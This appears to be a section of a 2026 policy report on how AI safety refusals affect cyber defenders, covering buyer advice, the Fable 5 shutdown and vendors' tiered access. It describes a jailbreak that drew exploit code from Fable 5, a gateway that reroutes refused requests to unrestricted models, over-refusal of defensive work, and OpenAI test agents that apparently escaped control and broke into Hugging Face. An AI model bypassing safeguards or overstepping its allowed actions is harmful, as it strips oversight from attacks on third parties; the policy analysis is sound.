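The same selection probably affects what buyers read about safeguards. The refusals that vendors describe may all have happened, but a vendor has little reason to write about a week in which a hosted model answered every request. Refusals are also unusually easy to sell against, because a buyer's analysts notice them at once but may never notice a wrong answer.

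### The 80% figure

Research published under a university's name can also involve a commercial interest. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from MIT Sloan, reported that groups using AI carried out 80.83% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells cyber-risk software. The paper also makes an early version of the handicap argument, arguing that limited resources and regulation slow defenders' use of AI while attackers use it "with fewer restrictions".

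The 80.83% is 2,272 attacks out of 2,811. Adding up the paper's tables shows that the 2,272 are all the 2024 attacks by eight gangs the authors had labelled as AI users, whether or not AI played a part in each attack. The authors present 2,811 as the total of recorded ransomware events, but it exactly equals the sum of the 2024 attacks by the ten gangs in a later table. The 80.83% therefore seems to be eight gangs' share of ten gangs' attacks, with every other gang left out. That later table calls all ten gangs "AI associated", which would make the figure 100%.

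Little evidence supported the labels. Siegel and colleagues even gave WannaCry and NotPetya, two worms from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. They also moved from "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI" to the much stronger claim that AI "drives" 80% of attacks. The trade press repeated the stronger version. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) wrote that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

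Security researchers then criticized the paper. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* quotes Kevin Beaumont, who monitors many of the ransomware gangs, calling the findings "almost complete nonsense". Beaumont also complained that Safe Security sold an AI product against the threat the paper described, and said that Siegel and other MIT academics sat on the company's advisory board without disclosing it in the paper. MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was being updated. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that ransomware gangs were using AI more and that someone should find a way to measure this.

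According to Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Beaumont said that incident responders kept finding the same old causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. The logs and bans from 2026 are far better evidence that attackers use AI, but they can't support a percentage for 2024.

### What advisers tell buyers to do

In his essay for Cisco Talos, Bianco tells security leaders to start by auditing their refusal rate, which he considers the most direct measure of the safety penalty. This is useful advice because no provider publishes a rate for a particular team's work. The audit should count vague answers and handovers to a weaker model as well as flat refusals. Someone should also read a sample by hand, because the program that Campbell and colleagues used to spot refusals disagreed with human readers on about a fifth of the answers they checked.

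In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) advise federal contractors to keep a similar record of when commercial models decline government work, but as a way to prove later what the technology wouldn't do.

The most common advice is to have a second model ready. Lee's article for the SANS Institute lists this first among three lessons from the Hugging Face break-in. The other two, which are unrelated to refusals, are to plant fake passwords and machines, because an AI attacker struggles to tell them from real ones, and to prepare for logs full of evidence the attacker has invented. The full post-mortem, which the Cloud Security Alliance distributes, adds tasks for a security chief's first week, month and quarter. It also recommends giving every AI agent a named human owner and deciding in advance who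 may shut it down.

In *AI defenders are fighting under rules their attackers don't have*, Milner and Weinberger extend the vetting to the operating system, containers and libraries that a self-run model runs on. Their employer, Echo, supplies secure versions of these, but the advice is sound because a team can't check all those components during an attack. They also say that providers should keep their safeguards.

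Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, told SecureWorld that a model a security team runs itself should be a backup, not a substitute for providers' guardrails. She argued that teams need one because no leading provider offers incident responders a verified way to get past refusals. This is an overstatement, since Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted-access schemes, though Talos's approved account still ran into blocks.

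Forrester's analysts focus on contracts, advising buyers to make vendors disclose which models their products use, where data goes and what guardrails apply. They also advise asking strategic vendors for a plan covering the next 12 to 24 months. This matters because any supplier can switch to Fable 5 overnight, so a team may start getting refusals from a product whose model it never chose.

### Four ways to run a model that won't refuse

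In his Cisco Talos essay, Bianco offers four options. He doesn't discuss who is responsible for misuse, so the last column is based on who runs each model and sets its limits.

| Option | Cost | Control | Data exposure | Who answers for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own hardware or a private cloud | High at the start; chips can take months to arrive; needs specialists | The organisation picks the model and its limits | Lowest on its own machines | The organisation |
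| Rented hosting | Less hardware to buy, but dedicated capacity is often scarce | The organisation picks the model; shared machines may bring filters back | The host holds the data | Mainly the organisation, within the host's terms |
| Automatic rerouting of refused requests | Low at the start; two systems to maintain | The provider's limits apply first, then the organisation's | The provider receives every request, including those it refuses | The organisation, for whatever the second model does |
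| Shared sector model | Members split it | Members decide together | Members' incident data goes to one shared system | Unclear until members agree |

Running a model privately removes the provider's monitoring along with its refusals. If an intruder takes over an employee's account and asks the model for attack code, no outside company will notice. The organisation has to keep its own logs and decide who reads them.

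Bianco names Baseten, Together AI, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft Foundry as rented hosting services that can run a customer's chosen model without adding refusals. Renting probably suits more teams than buying chips does. But he warns that when dedicated machines run out, a team may have to use shared ones, with the same guardrails and data-sharing worries it wanted to escape.

With automatic rerouting, a gateway detects when a model refuses a request and sends the request to a smaller, unrestricted model. Bianco says this guarantees a response, but the response may be wrong. The original model's provider also still receives requests that its monitoring may flag, and it may suspend the account if it sees enough of them. When malware writers plant text in their files to provoke refusals, the gateway would send those files to the smaller model too.

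Bianco calls the shared model the most speculative option and the one that interests him most. Companies in many industries already exchange threat information through joint organisations, and he proposes that they pay for a model together. The savings depend on members needing it at different times. A system built to serve five of fifty members at once would be overloaded if an attack hit the whole sector and all fifty needed it.

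### Testing models on a team's own work

A refusal audit can mislead a buyer who measures nothing else. Suppose a team gives two models the same 200 tasks from its own past work. Model A refuses 20 and gets another 30 wrong, so it completes 150. Model B refuses none but gets 70 wrong, so it completes 130. Model B looks better if the team counts only refusals, but Model A completes 20 more tasks.

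A gateway could send A's refused tasks to B. If B succeeds on those about as often as on the rest (65%), it completes 13 of the 20:

| | Model A | Model B | A first, then B for refused tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 30 | 70 | 37 |
| Done | 150 | 130 | 163 |

The combination does best, which supports the advice to keep a second model. It doesn't support replacing A with B.

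However, some tasks may matter more than others, and a plain count overstates A's usefulness if A refuses the ones that matter most in an attack. On the same assumption about B, choosing B alone becomes better once a refused task is worth a little over two and a half ordinary ones. Refused tasks might well be worth that much to a team that mostly reverse engineers malware, but probably not to one that mostly reads logs.

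Wrong answers can also do more harm than refusals. If an analyst loses 15 minutes to a refusal and an hour to a wrong answer, A wastes 35 hours over the 200 tasks and B wastes 70. Wrongly classifying a compromised machine as clean could do much more damage than an hour's lost work.

The number of tasks matters too. A gap of 20 tasks out of 200 is about twice the variation chance would typically produce, but the same percentages on 50 tasks would give a gap of 5, which chance could easily explain. CyberExperts reports that in Talos's log test of 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting, none was best for everything and higher reasoning settings sometimes made results worse. The site advises recording speed, consistency and cost as well as refusals. A team would need to repeat its test after each major update, since Anthropic alone changed its safeguards several times in the second half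 of 2026.

### Has purchasing changed?

Nobody seems to have published sales figures for unrestricted models, a private contract that limits refusals, or a survey of how refusals affect security teams' choice of model. Advice is plentiful, but it doesn't show what buyers do.

Sales figures would not reflect much of the change anyway, because open-weight models are free to download. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 without buying a model. *Using Gemma4 with Ollama* (Bruneau, 2026) describes trying a small open-weight model on malware collected by a sensor and comparing its conclusions with those of other tools. Such trials could be common and still not appear in any vendor's accounts.

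Even a clear move away from hosted models would be hard to explain, because refusals were only one of the changes that Anthropic's customers faced in June 2026. Forrester points out that the new 30-day retention rule overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept no data, and that customers could not opt out. O'Connor (2026), in *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review*, discusses the export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide overnight. A team that left Anthropic that summer might have done so to protect its data or avoid another shutdown, without ever having met a refusal.

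### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US military's dispute with Anthropic was about a supplier's contractual limits. Anthropic barred the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. Anthropic refused them on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

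The government argued that Anthropic might "pull the plug" because of its views on AI safety, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic replied that it cannot control its models after deployment. That reply fits a copy installed on the government's own network better than the hosted service, where Anthropic can change a classifier for every customer. Meanwhile, the government was looking for a way to use Mythos against cyber threats.

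On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the government. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its information systems, by the department or its contractors, posed a national-security risk. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, a post on a conservative legal blog, Eastman (2026) interprets the ruling to mean that the Pentagon needn't rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

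That reading is close to Bianco's argument that a customer should have the final say over its AI. But the court was deciding whether the department had enough support under a procurement law, and it didn't find that safeguards slow defenders down. Its reasoning also may not apply to private companies, since few would suffer a national-security loss if a supplier changed a model.

The ruling may not last. In a California court, Anthropic largely won its challenge to a parallel designation, made under a different law, on free-speech grounds (Mealey's, *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*). In October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November,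 Morse thought a rehearing was likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The dispute affected other buyers almost immediately. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned defence contractors in March that their customers might tell them not to use Anthropic's products on covered work. Sales figures would look the same whether a contractor dropped Claude for this reason or because it was tired of refusals.

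### A federal clause against refusals

On 6 March, the day of the removal order, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for federal agencies, issued a draft clause for AI systems. Under the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of its supplier's discretionary policies. Under the draft, suppliers wouldn't have to retrain the model.

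Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) reads this as covering filters and guardrails that act while the model is running. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objects that the draft didn't define "discretionary policies" and that suppliers can't easily separate safety training from the rest of a model. The difference between runtime filters and safety training would have mattered for security work, because most of Fable 5.1's unwanted blocks seem to come from the classifiers around it. A federal analyst might have avoided most of them without the model being retrained.

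The draft also banned foreign AI, so contractors couldn't have used GLM-5.2 as a fallback on federal work. Under a strict reading of both rules, they would have needed an American model that refused nothing as a matter of policy.

Industry objected strongly, and the revised clause of 17 June dropped the ban on refusals. It also dropped the licence to use a system for any lawful government purpose, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) confirms. One of the largest buyers in the world had asked suppliers for AI that wouldn't refuse on policy grounds, then withdrew the request just over three months later. The revision also softened the ban on foreign AI, but contractors would still have to maximise their use of American models, which makes it awkward to fall back on Chinese ones.

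Pullin and colleagues describe other terms that remained in the June version. A contractor would have to give at least 30 days' notice before replacing a model, and report within seven days any change that might raise safety concerns or make answers less truthful. Such notice would largely address Bianco's complaint about unannounced model changes, and a private buyer could ask for it without asking the provider to remove any safeguard.

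## How have the arguments shaped government policy?

The biggest test of these arguments in Washington came in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 because researchers had found a way past its safeguards. More than a hundred security leaders asked the government to reverse the decision, arguing partly that defenders needed the model. Defenders regained access within three weeks, but with a stricter classifier that blocked more of their ordinary work.

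### Release, shutdown and return

Anthropic's account and press reports give this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump issues an executive order on advanced AI that disclaims any licensing of models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public with strong security safeguards, and Mythos 5 to vetted partners with fewer |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
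| 14 June | Security leaders publish an open letter against the directive |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

The US government's directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and hosts its models. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and didn't specify the security concern. It covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it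 suspended access for everyone.

Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) points out that the government had now done what its 2 June order said it wouldn't. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that officials did not publish the directive. One official did confirm to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent it.

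Anthropic used the vendors' complaint in its own defence, writing that its safeguards were "so strong that many users have complained that they are overly broad". Such complaints are weak evidence that the safeguards are strong, because a poor classifier can block many harmless requests and still miss harmful ones.

### Who signed the letter

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter. He is now chief product officer at Corridor, an AI security startup. The letter asked Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to lift the directive. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* counted over 40 signatures on the first evening. SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives.

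Many signatories work for security vendors. They include the chief executives of Sophos, Socket and VulnCheck, a co-founder of Veracode, and Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. Sandra McLeod, head of security at Zoom, and Bryan Payne, who is responsible for product security at Adobe, are closer to ordinary buyers. The 26 heads of security who signed include those of Sophos and Socket, so not all of them are buyers. Engineers at Google and Nvidia also signed. The press named few academics, and the closest to that description are Paul Vixie, a computer scientist, and Stamos, who founded the Stanford Internet Observatory.

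The signatories' commercial interests were mixed. A company that builds its product on a hosted model, or uses one to protect itself, loses when access to the model ends suddenly, but a company that sells an uncensored model might have gained customers from the shutdown.

### Do the letter's claims fit together?

The signatories defended Fable 5 against a ban, but also wrote that its strict guardrails had become a "source of humor in the cyber community on launch day". They called Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and weaponising flaws, and complained that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". SC Media reports that Zack Korman, cofounder of the AI security startup Embroidery, objected that these statements "contradict each other".

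The signatories' best-supported claim is that Amazon's researchers had got nothing from Fable 5 that other models couldn't produce. Anthropic later tested this and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It also says that CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

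These tests don't show that Mythos-class models are "not uniquely good". On 30 June Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws "more effectively than any other model". Stamos was also more careful when speaking to Hendrix (2026) than in the letter. In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, he said that Mythos is probably the best model for finding bugs, but not "the unbeatable cyber God" of its reputation. He thinks the real threshold came in 2025, when models such as Opus 4.5 overtook human bug finders. But he also said that Mythos is really good at writing working exploits, whereas the letter had said that such models were not uniquely good at weaponising flaws.

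"Not uniquely good" and "the best models" don't strictly conflict, because a model can be the best available while being only slightly better than its rivals. But losing a model with such a small lead is only a slight loss. The signatories' argument requires a lead small enough that the ban protected nobody, yet large enough that it hurt defenders.

Stamos gives the best reply to Korman by distinguishing Fable from Mythos. The two share a base, but Fable refuses to build full working attacks, which Mythos is especially good at. Attackers therefore lost little when Fable disappeared, while defenders lost a strong model for writing secure code and automating the detection of attacks. This argument works only if Fable's safeguards do stop attackers, so anyone who believes that safeguards restrict only defenders can't make it.

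Critics can mock the safeguards as too strict and still think they work. But the stricter the safeguards were, the less defenders lost in the shutdown. Fable 5 handed its flagged requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout, so defenders lost almost nothing on those requests. Stamos also said it was lucky that Fable had been out for only about a week, because companies hadn't yet built it into critical systems. He thought that losing Opus 4.8 the same way would have caused serious failures around the world. He seems to have worried mainly about what the government might do next time.

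Korman's other objection was that most defenders would have no access to Mythos even after the ban ended. SC Media reports that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted defenders, has about 200 members. But some members maintain widely used software, so their fixes can protect people who can't use the model. Moussouris asked the government to restore access for defenders generally, including those in Glasswing.

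Davi Ottenheimer, a security industry veteran, accused some signatories of playing down Mythos's attack abilities after earlier presenting them as a threat. He also criticized the ban. In flyingpenguin's *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics*, he argues that a coherent control would cover every model with the same ability, and that this one singled out a company the administration disliked. His accusation bears more on the signatories' credibility than on whether other models could do what Fable did. Someone who feared Mythos in April could reasonably have revised that view by June, as rival models improved. But the change of emphasis also suited security companies, which profit from fear of AI attackers and, when they depend on a hosted model, from calm about that model.

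### The argument about China

In the national version of the handicap argument, the United States and China take the place of defenders and attackers. According to this argument, users will move to Chinese models because American models carry limits and Chinese ones don't, and the United States will lose its lead. Stamos told Hendrix he would tell officials, "You think we are winning. We are losing." In August, senators complained of the administration's "unpredictable approach" and warned that without consistent policy Americans would "be incentivized to migrate" to foreign models, according to Fortune (2026).

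People who make this argument often don't distinguish between limits that a provider sets and limits that the government sets. The senators were objecting to the government's limits. Stamos cites Niels Provos, a former Google security engineer, who expects companies to keep an open-weight model as a backup because they can no longer rely on American providers. Vendors give the same advice because of refusals, but the reason here is that a government can switch off a hosted model, and removing every refusal would not have kept Fable 5 online on 12 June.

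There is also little evidence that refusals drive users to Chinese models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports a surge in their use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, and links it to efforts to cut costs. Customers who switch to save money would do so even if American models never refused anything. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told Fortune that the senators' explanation seemed to miss much of what makes Chinese models attractive.

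The argument also combines a commercial claim with a security claim. Hugging Face, an American company, turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after other models refused its requests. This gave the Chinese model prestige, but Hugging Face was able to finish its investigation. American AI companies can lose business because of safeguards without American defenders being worse protected, as long as those defenders can still get Chinese models.

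Defenders blocked by safeguards on American models might not be able to switch to Chinese ones. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes officials considering ways to discourage or block the use of Chinese models, including purchasing rules and trade restrictions. A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists objected that a ban would have kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2. Axios describes American alternatives as limited, so a ban combined with strict safeguards at home would leave blocked defenders with few good options.

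Competition with China can support opposite policies. Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have warned of the risks of Chinese models, while Nvidia's chief executive calls them "excellent". Each position suits the company's business, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete with cheap open models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them. Some analysts quoted by teiss accepted that American guardrails were "creating a competitive opening" but warned against using the Hugging Face incident as a reason to loosen them.

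### David Sacks in June and July

David Sacks, who still advises President Trump on AI, first defended the government's response to a weak safeguard and then attacked safeguards for being too strong. He had been worried about competition all along. On 8 June, the day before Fable 5 came out, he warned that overregulation could make America lose its six-to-nine-month lead over China (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

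Five days later, Sacks set out the administration's case for the directive in a post, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. He said the government would lift the restriction once Anthropic fixed the problem. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and didn't justify recalling the model. Both accounts could be accurate if Amodei refused because he thought the bypass was minor.

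By late June the White House had also asked OpenAI to delay a broad release of GPT-5.6. Sacks now wrote that Trump had chosen a pro-innovation strategy a year earlier and "We deviate from that strategy at our peril", according to Axios. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race" (Axios, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*, 2026). Days later, responding to the Hugging Face case, he argued against limits on tasks that Chinese models can already handle, saying, "We're only making ourselves less competitive." Forlini also quotes him as saying that the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security".

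Sacks also cited a claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) cautions that the claim came from one developer, not a benchmark.

Sacks's June and July positions are consistent if he would restrict only abilities unique to American models. In June he believed the bypass gave the public access to Mythos's hacking abilities, which he called a cyberweapon. In July he was talking about log analysis and bug fixing, which Chinese models could do. He also said in July that America could win "while addressing risks in a targeted way", so he didn't oppose every limit.

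But Sacks's July rule doesn't fit the evidence from June. By Anthropic's account, a Chinese model could find the same flaws as Fable 5 and produce the same demonstration, so for those tasks the rule would have given the government no reason to act. Sacks may have misjudged what the bypass exposed, or had information that the government never released. He may also have changed his mind as Chinese models improved and the controls spread to OpenAI.

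Sacks's demands also conflicted in practice. In June he wanted Anthropic to close the gap, and Anthropic closed it with a classifier that flags more harmless debugging. A month later he complained about guardrails that obstruct defenders. The fix he had asked for made safeguards stricter for legitimate users, although it can't explain all of Hugging Face's trouble, because the older Opus model refused as well. By September he was saying that developers are responsible for making their technology safe and that fears of AI were "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

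### What the letter can and can't take credit for

The government did what the signatories asked, but their letter may have had little to do with it. The day before the letter appeared, Sacks had said that Anthropic should fix the bypass and the government would then relent, and the controls ended on roughly those terms. Two days after the letter, Stamos told Hendrix that officials should accept Anthropic's changes to the classifier and "call that a victory". Somebody in the administration may have listened to him, but it already had a similar plan.

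The order in which access returned is slightly better evidence. MeriTalk reports that Mythos 5 went first to US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which is consistent with the argument that defenders need the best models. But Anthropic had been releasing Mythos this way since April, so the government may just have copied the company's approach.

When Lutnick lifted the controls, he said that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The leadership language echoes the national argument, though administration officials had used it long before June. Lutnick did not mention defenders losing time in the quoted statement.

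Anthropic also made concessions, promising the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, suggests that the company wanted to settle the dispute partly because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would have worried that the government could switch off the company's main product.

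The safeguard may not have been the government's main concern. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials hadn't raised this in their conversations about the bypass. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that the administration's hostility toward Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motives. If suspicion about China or hostility toward Anthropic was the main reason for the decision, evidence about how safeguards affect defenders would have had little bearing on it.

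The clearest effect was that safeguards became stricter, the opposite of what vendors wanted. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris recalls warning that fixing such bypasses would slow defenders, and writes, "That is exactly what happened." She also argues that every American developer now has a reason to block too much, since the government might single out the next company whose safeguards fail. Her company sells help with managing vulnerabilities, so she has an interest, but she also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. She wants to remove only the guardrails most likely to catch defenders.

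### Do later measures deal with refusals?

The General Services Administration's draft contract clause dealt more directly with refusals than any other federal text. The agency dropped the clause's ban on refusals on 17 June, while Fable 5 was offline. The order of 2 June, which came before the dispute, did the most for defenders' access. According to Insurance Journal, federal agencies could use Mythos and similar models under the order to find and repair weak spots in their own systems. That helps the government's defenders but not a private company whose analyst meets a refusal.

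On 29 September several AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Neither commitment requires a company to count how often it blocks legitimate work.

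In early December, Congress was considering three major AI proposals. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. These provisions address harm that models might do, but none protects defenders from unnecessary refusals.

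A formal process could still help defenders indirectly. Stamos compared the June directive with the grounding of an aircraft. When regulators ground a Boeing plane, the company knows which rule it broke and what it must do to fly again, but Anthropic had no written standard to meet. A company that doesn't know what is allowed has good reason to make its safeguards overly cautious, which means blocking more harmless requests. Stamos would apply the rules only to a model's ability to build complete, working exploits, so developers could still let their models look for bugs. He also expects open-weight Chinese models to be far beyond Mythos within a year, so even a well-written rule like this might not stay useful for long.

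The three bills could also make safeguards stricter. If a regulator can block a model for giving attackers too much help but has no duty to measure the help that defenders lose, developers have a reason to make their classifiers block more readily. The liability in the SAFE AI Act is less likely to have this effect, because it concerns what a model does on its own, as when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer could reduce that risk by reviewing an agent's actions before they happen, without refusing more questions from analysts.

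Regulators could measure both errors by testing each safeguard on genuine defensive requests as well as on attacks. The accord leaves time for this, since the minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027.

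## How do the arguments change what AI companies do?

AI companies have answered complaints about refusals mainly by loosening safeguards for defenders they have vetted. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic turned small programs for trusted users into product lines with several levels of access. Complaints clearly caused some of the changes, but the companies had already planned others, and pressure from the US government sometimes made safeguards stricter.

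### What a company can see

In an ordinary month, an AI company hears mostly that its safeguards are too strict. Customers who are blocked soon complain in public, and the company loses revenue if they leave. It seldom learns about the attacks it prevented, because nobody can identify the targets, such as a hospital, that a criminal would otherwise have hacked.

Publicised misuse suddenly pushes companies the other way. One report by Amazon's researchers led to the June export controls, which left Anthropic without its two newest models for more than two weeks. In November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and missed warnings before the attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). OpenAI was running those agents in its own tests with reduced safeguards,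 so the suit gives companies more reason to contain their tests than to refuse their customers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict safeguards cost a company $2 million a month in lost business and cut the monthly chance of a ban from 2% to 0.5%. If a ban would cost $200 million, the safeguards save $3 million a month on average, so they are worth keeping. But even without them, a ban would come only about once in fifty months. A manager looking at one year's accounts would see $24 million in lost sales, and most likely there would have been no ban that year even without the safeguards. This calculation also leaves out the harm to victims of attacks, which the company doesn't pay for unless somebody sues.

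A ban on one company may also make its rivals more careful. OpenAI added stronger safeguards to GPT-5.6 Sol when it limited that model's release in June at the government's request. But the reasons it gave were the model's new abilities and uncertain risks, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026) records that OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to "critical cyber defenders" in April, before the ban, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had criticised Anthropic for restricting Mythos in the same way.

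Developers of open-weight models have less to gain from safeguards. Users who dislike refusals can remove the safeguards instead of switching to another model, and attackers can remove them too. The developer can't see refusals or misuse on other people's machines, and investigators may never find out which model an attacker used. The developer's main chance to be careful is before it releases the weights, as when Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for eleven days. Many of these developers also sell hosted access, where their incentives are much like OpenAI's.

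### OpenAI's route: check the user, then loosen the model

OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it would try tiered access for defenders, and launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the policy as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refused vetted users less often.

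Organisations applying for access may have to describe their security skills, the work they want to do and the account they will use. OpenAI also considers identity, risk and the applicant's ability to "strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A commercial contract doesn't guarantee access to the most permissive model. Members need logins that resist phishing, and individual members have had to use hardware security keys since September. These login rules matter because a thief would get more from an approved account than from an ordinary one.

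OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how approving a user changes the model's responses. In its example, a user asks for a working exploit for a published vulnerability, to check that a fix works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 either flags the chat or offers safer help, such as a scanner that looks for the vulnerable version. With trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and tries it on a test program. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber will aim the exploit at a live website. For approved users of GPT-5.5, the safeguards still block credential theft and attacks on other people's systems.

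In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer safeguards that screen security requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often each version completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together:

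| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference in this test, because the model itself still refused. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue for malware analysis and incident response rather than for building attacks, so the test doesn't show that the tier is useless. But a buyer who hears that a provider has "removed the guardrails" should ask whether the model's training still makes it refuse.

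GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI thinks this is partly because GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writes shorter reports. Sol also did best on ExploitBench under the standard limit on steps.

OpenAI has been more cautious with stronger models. GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release the model but give its most advanced security features only to a small group of testers. In November, OpenAI introduced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it trained to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set.

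### Anthropic's route: one model under two names

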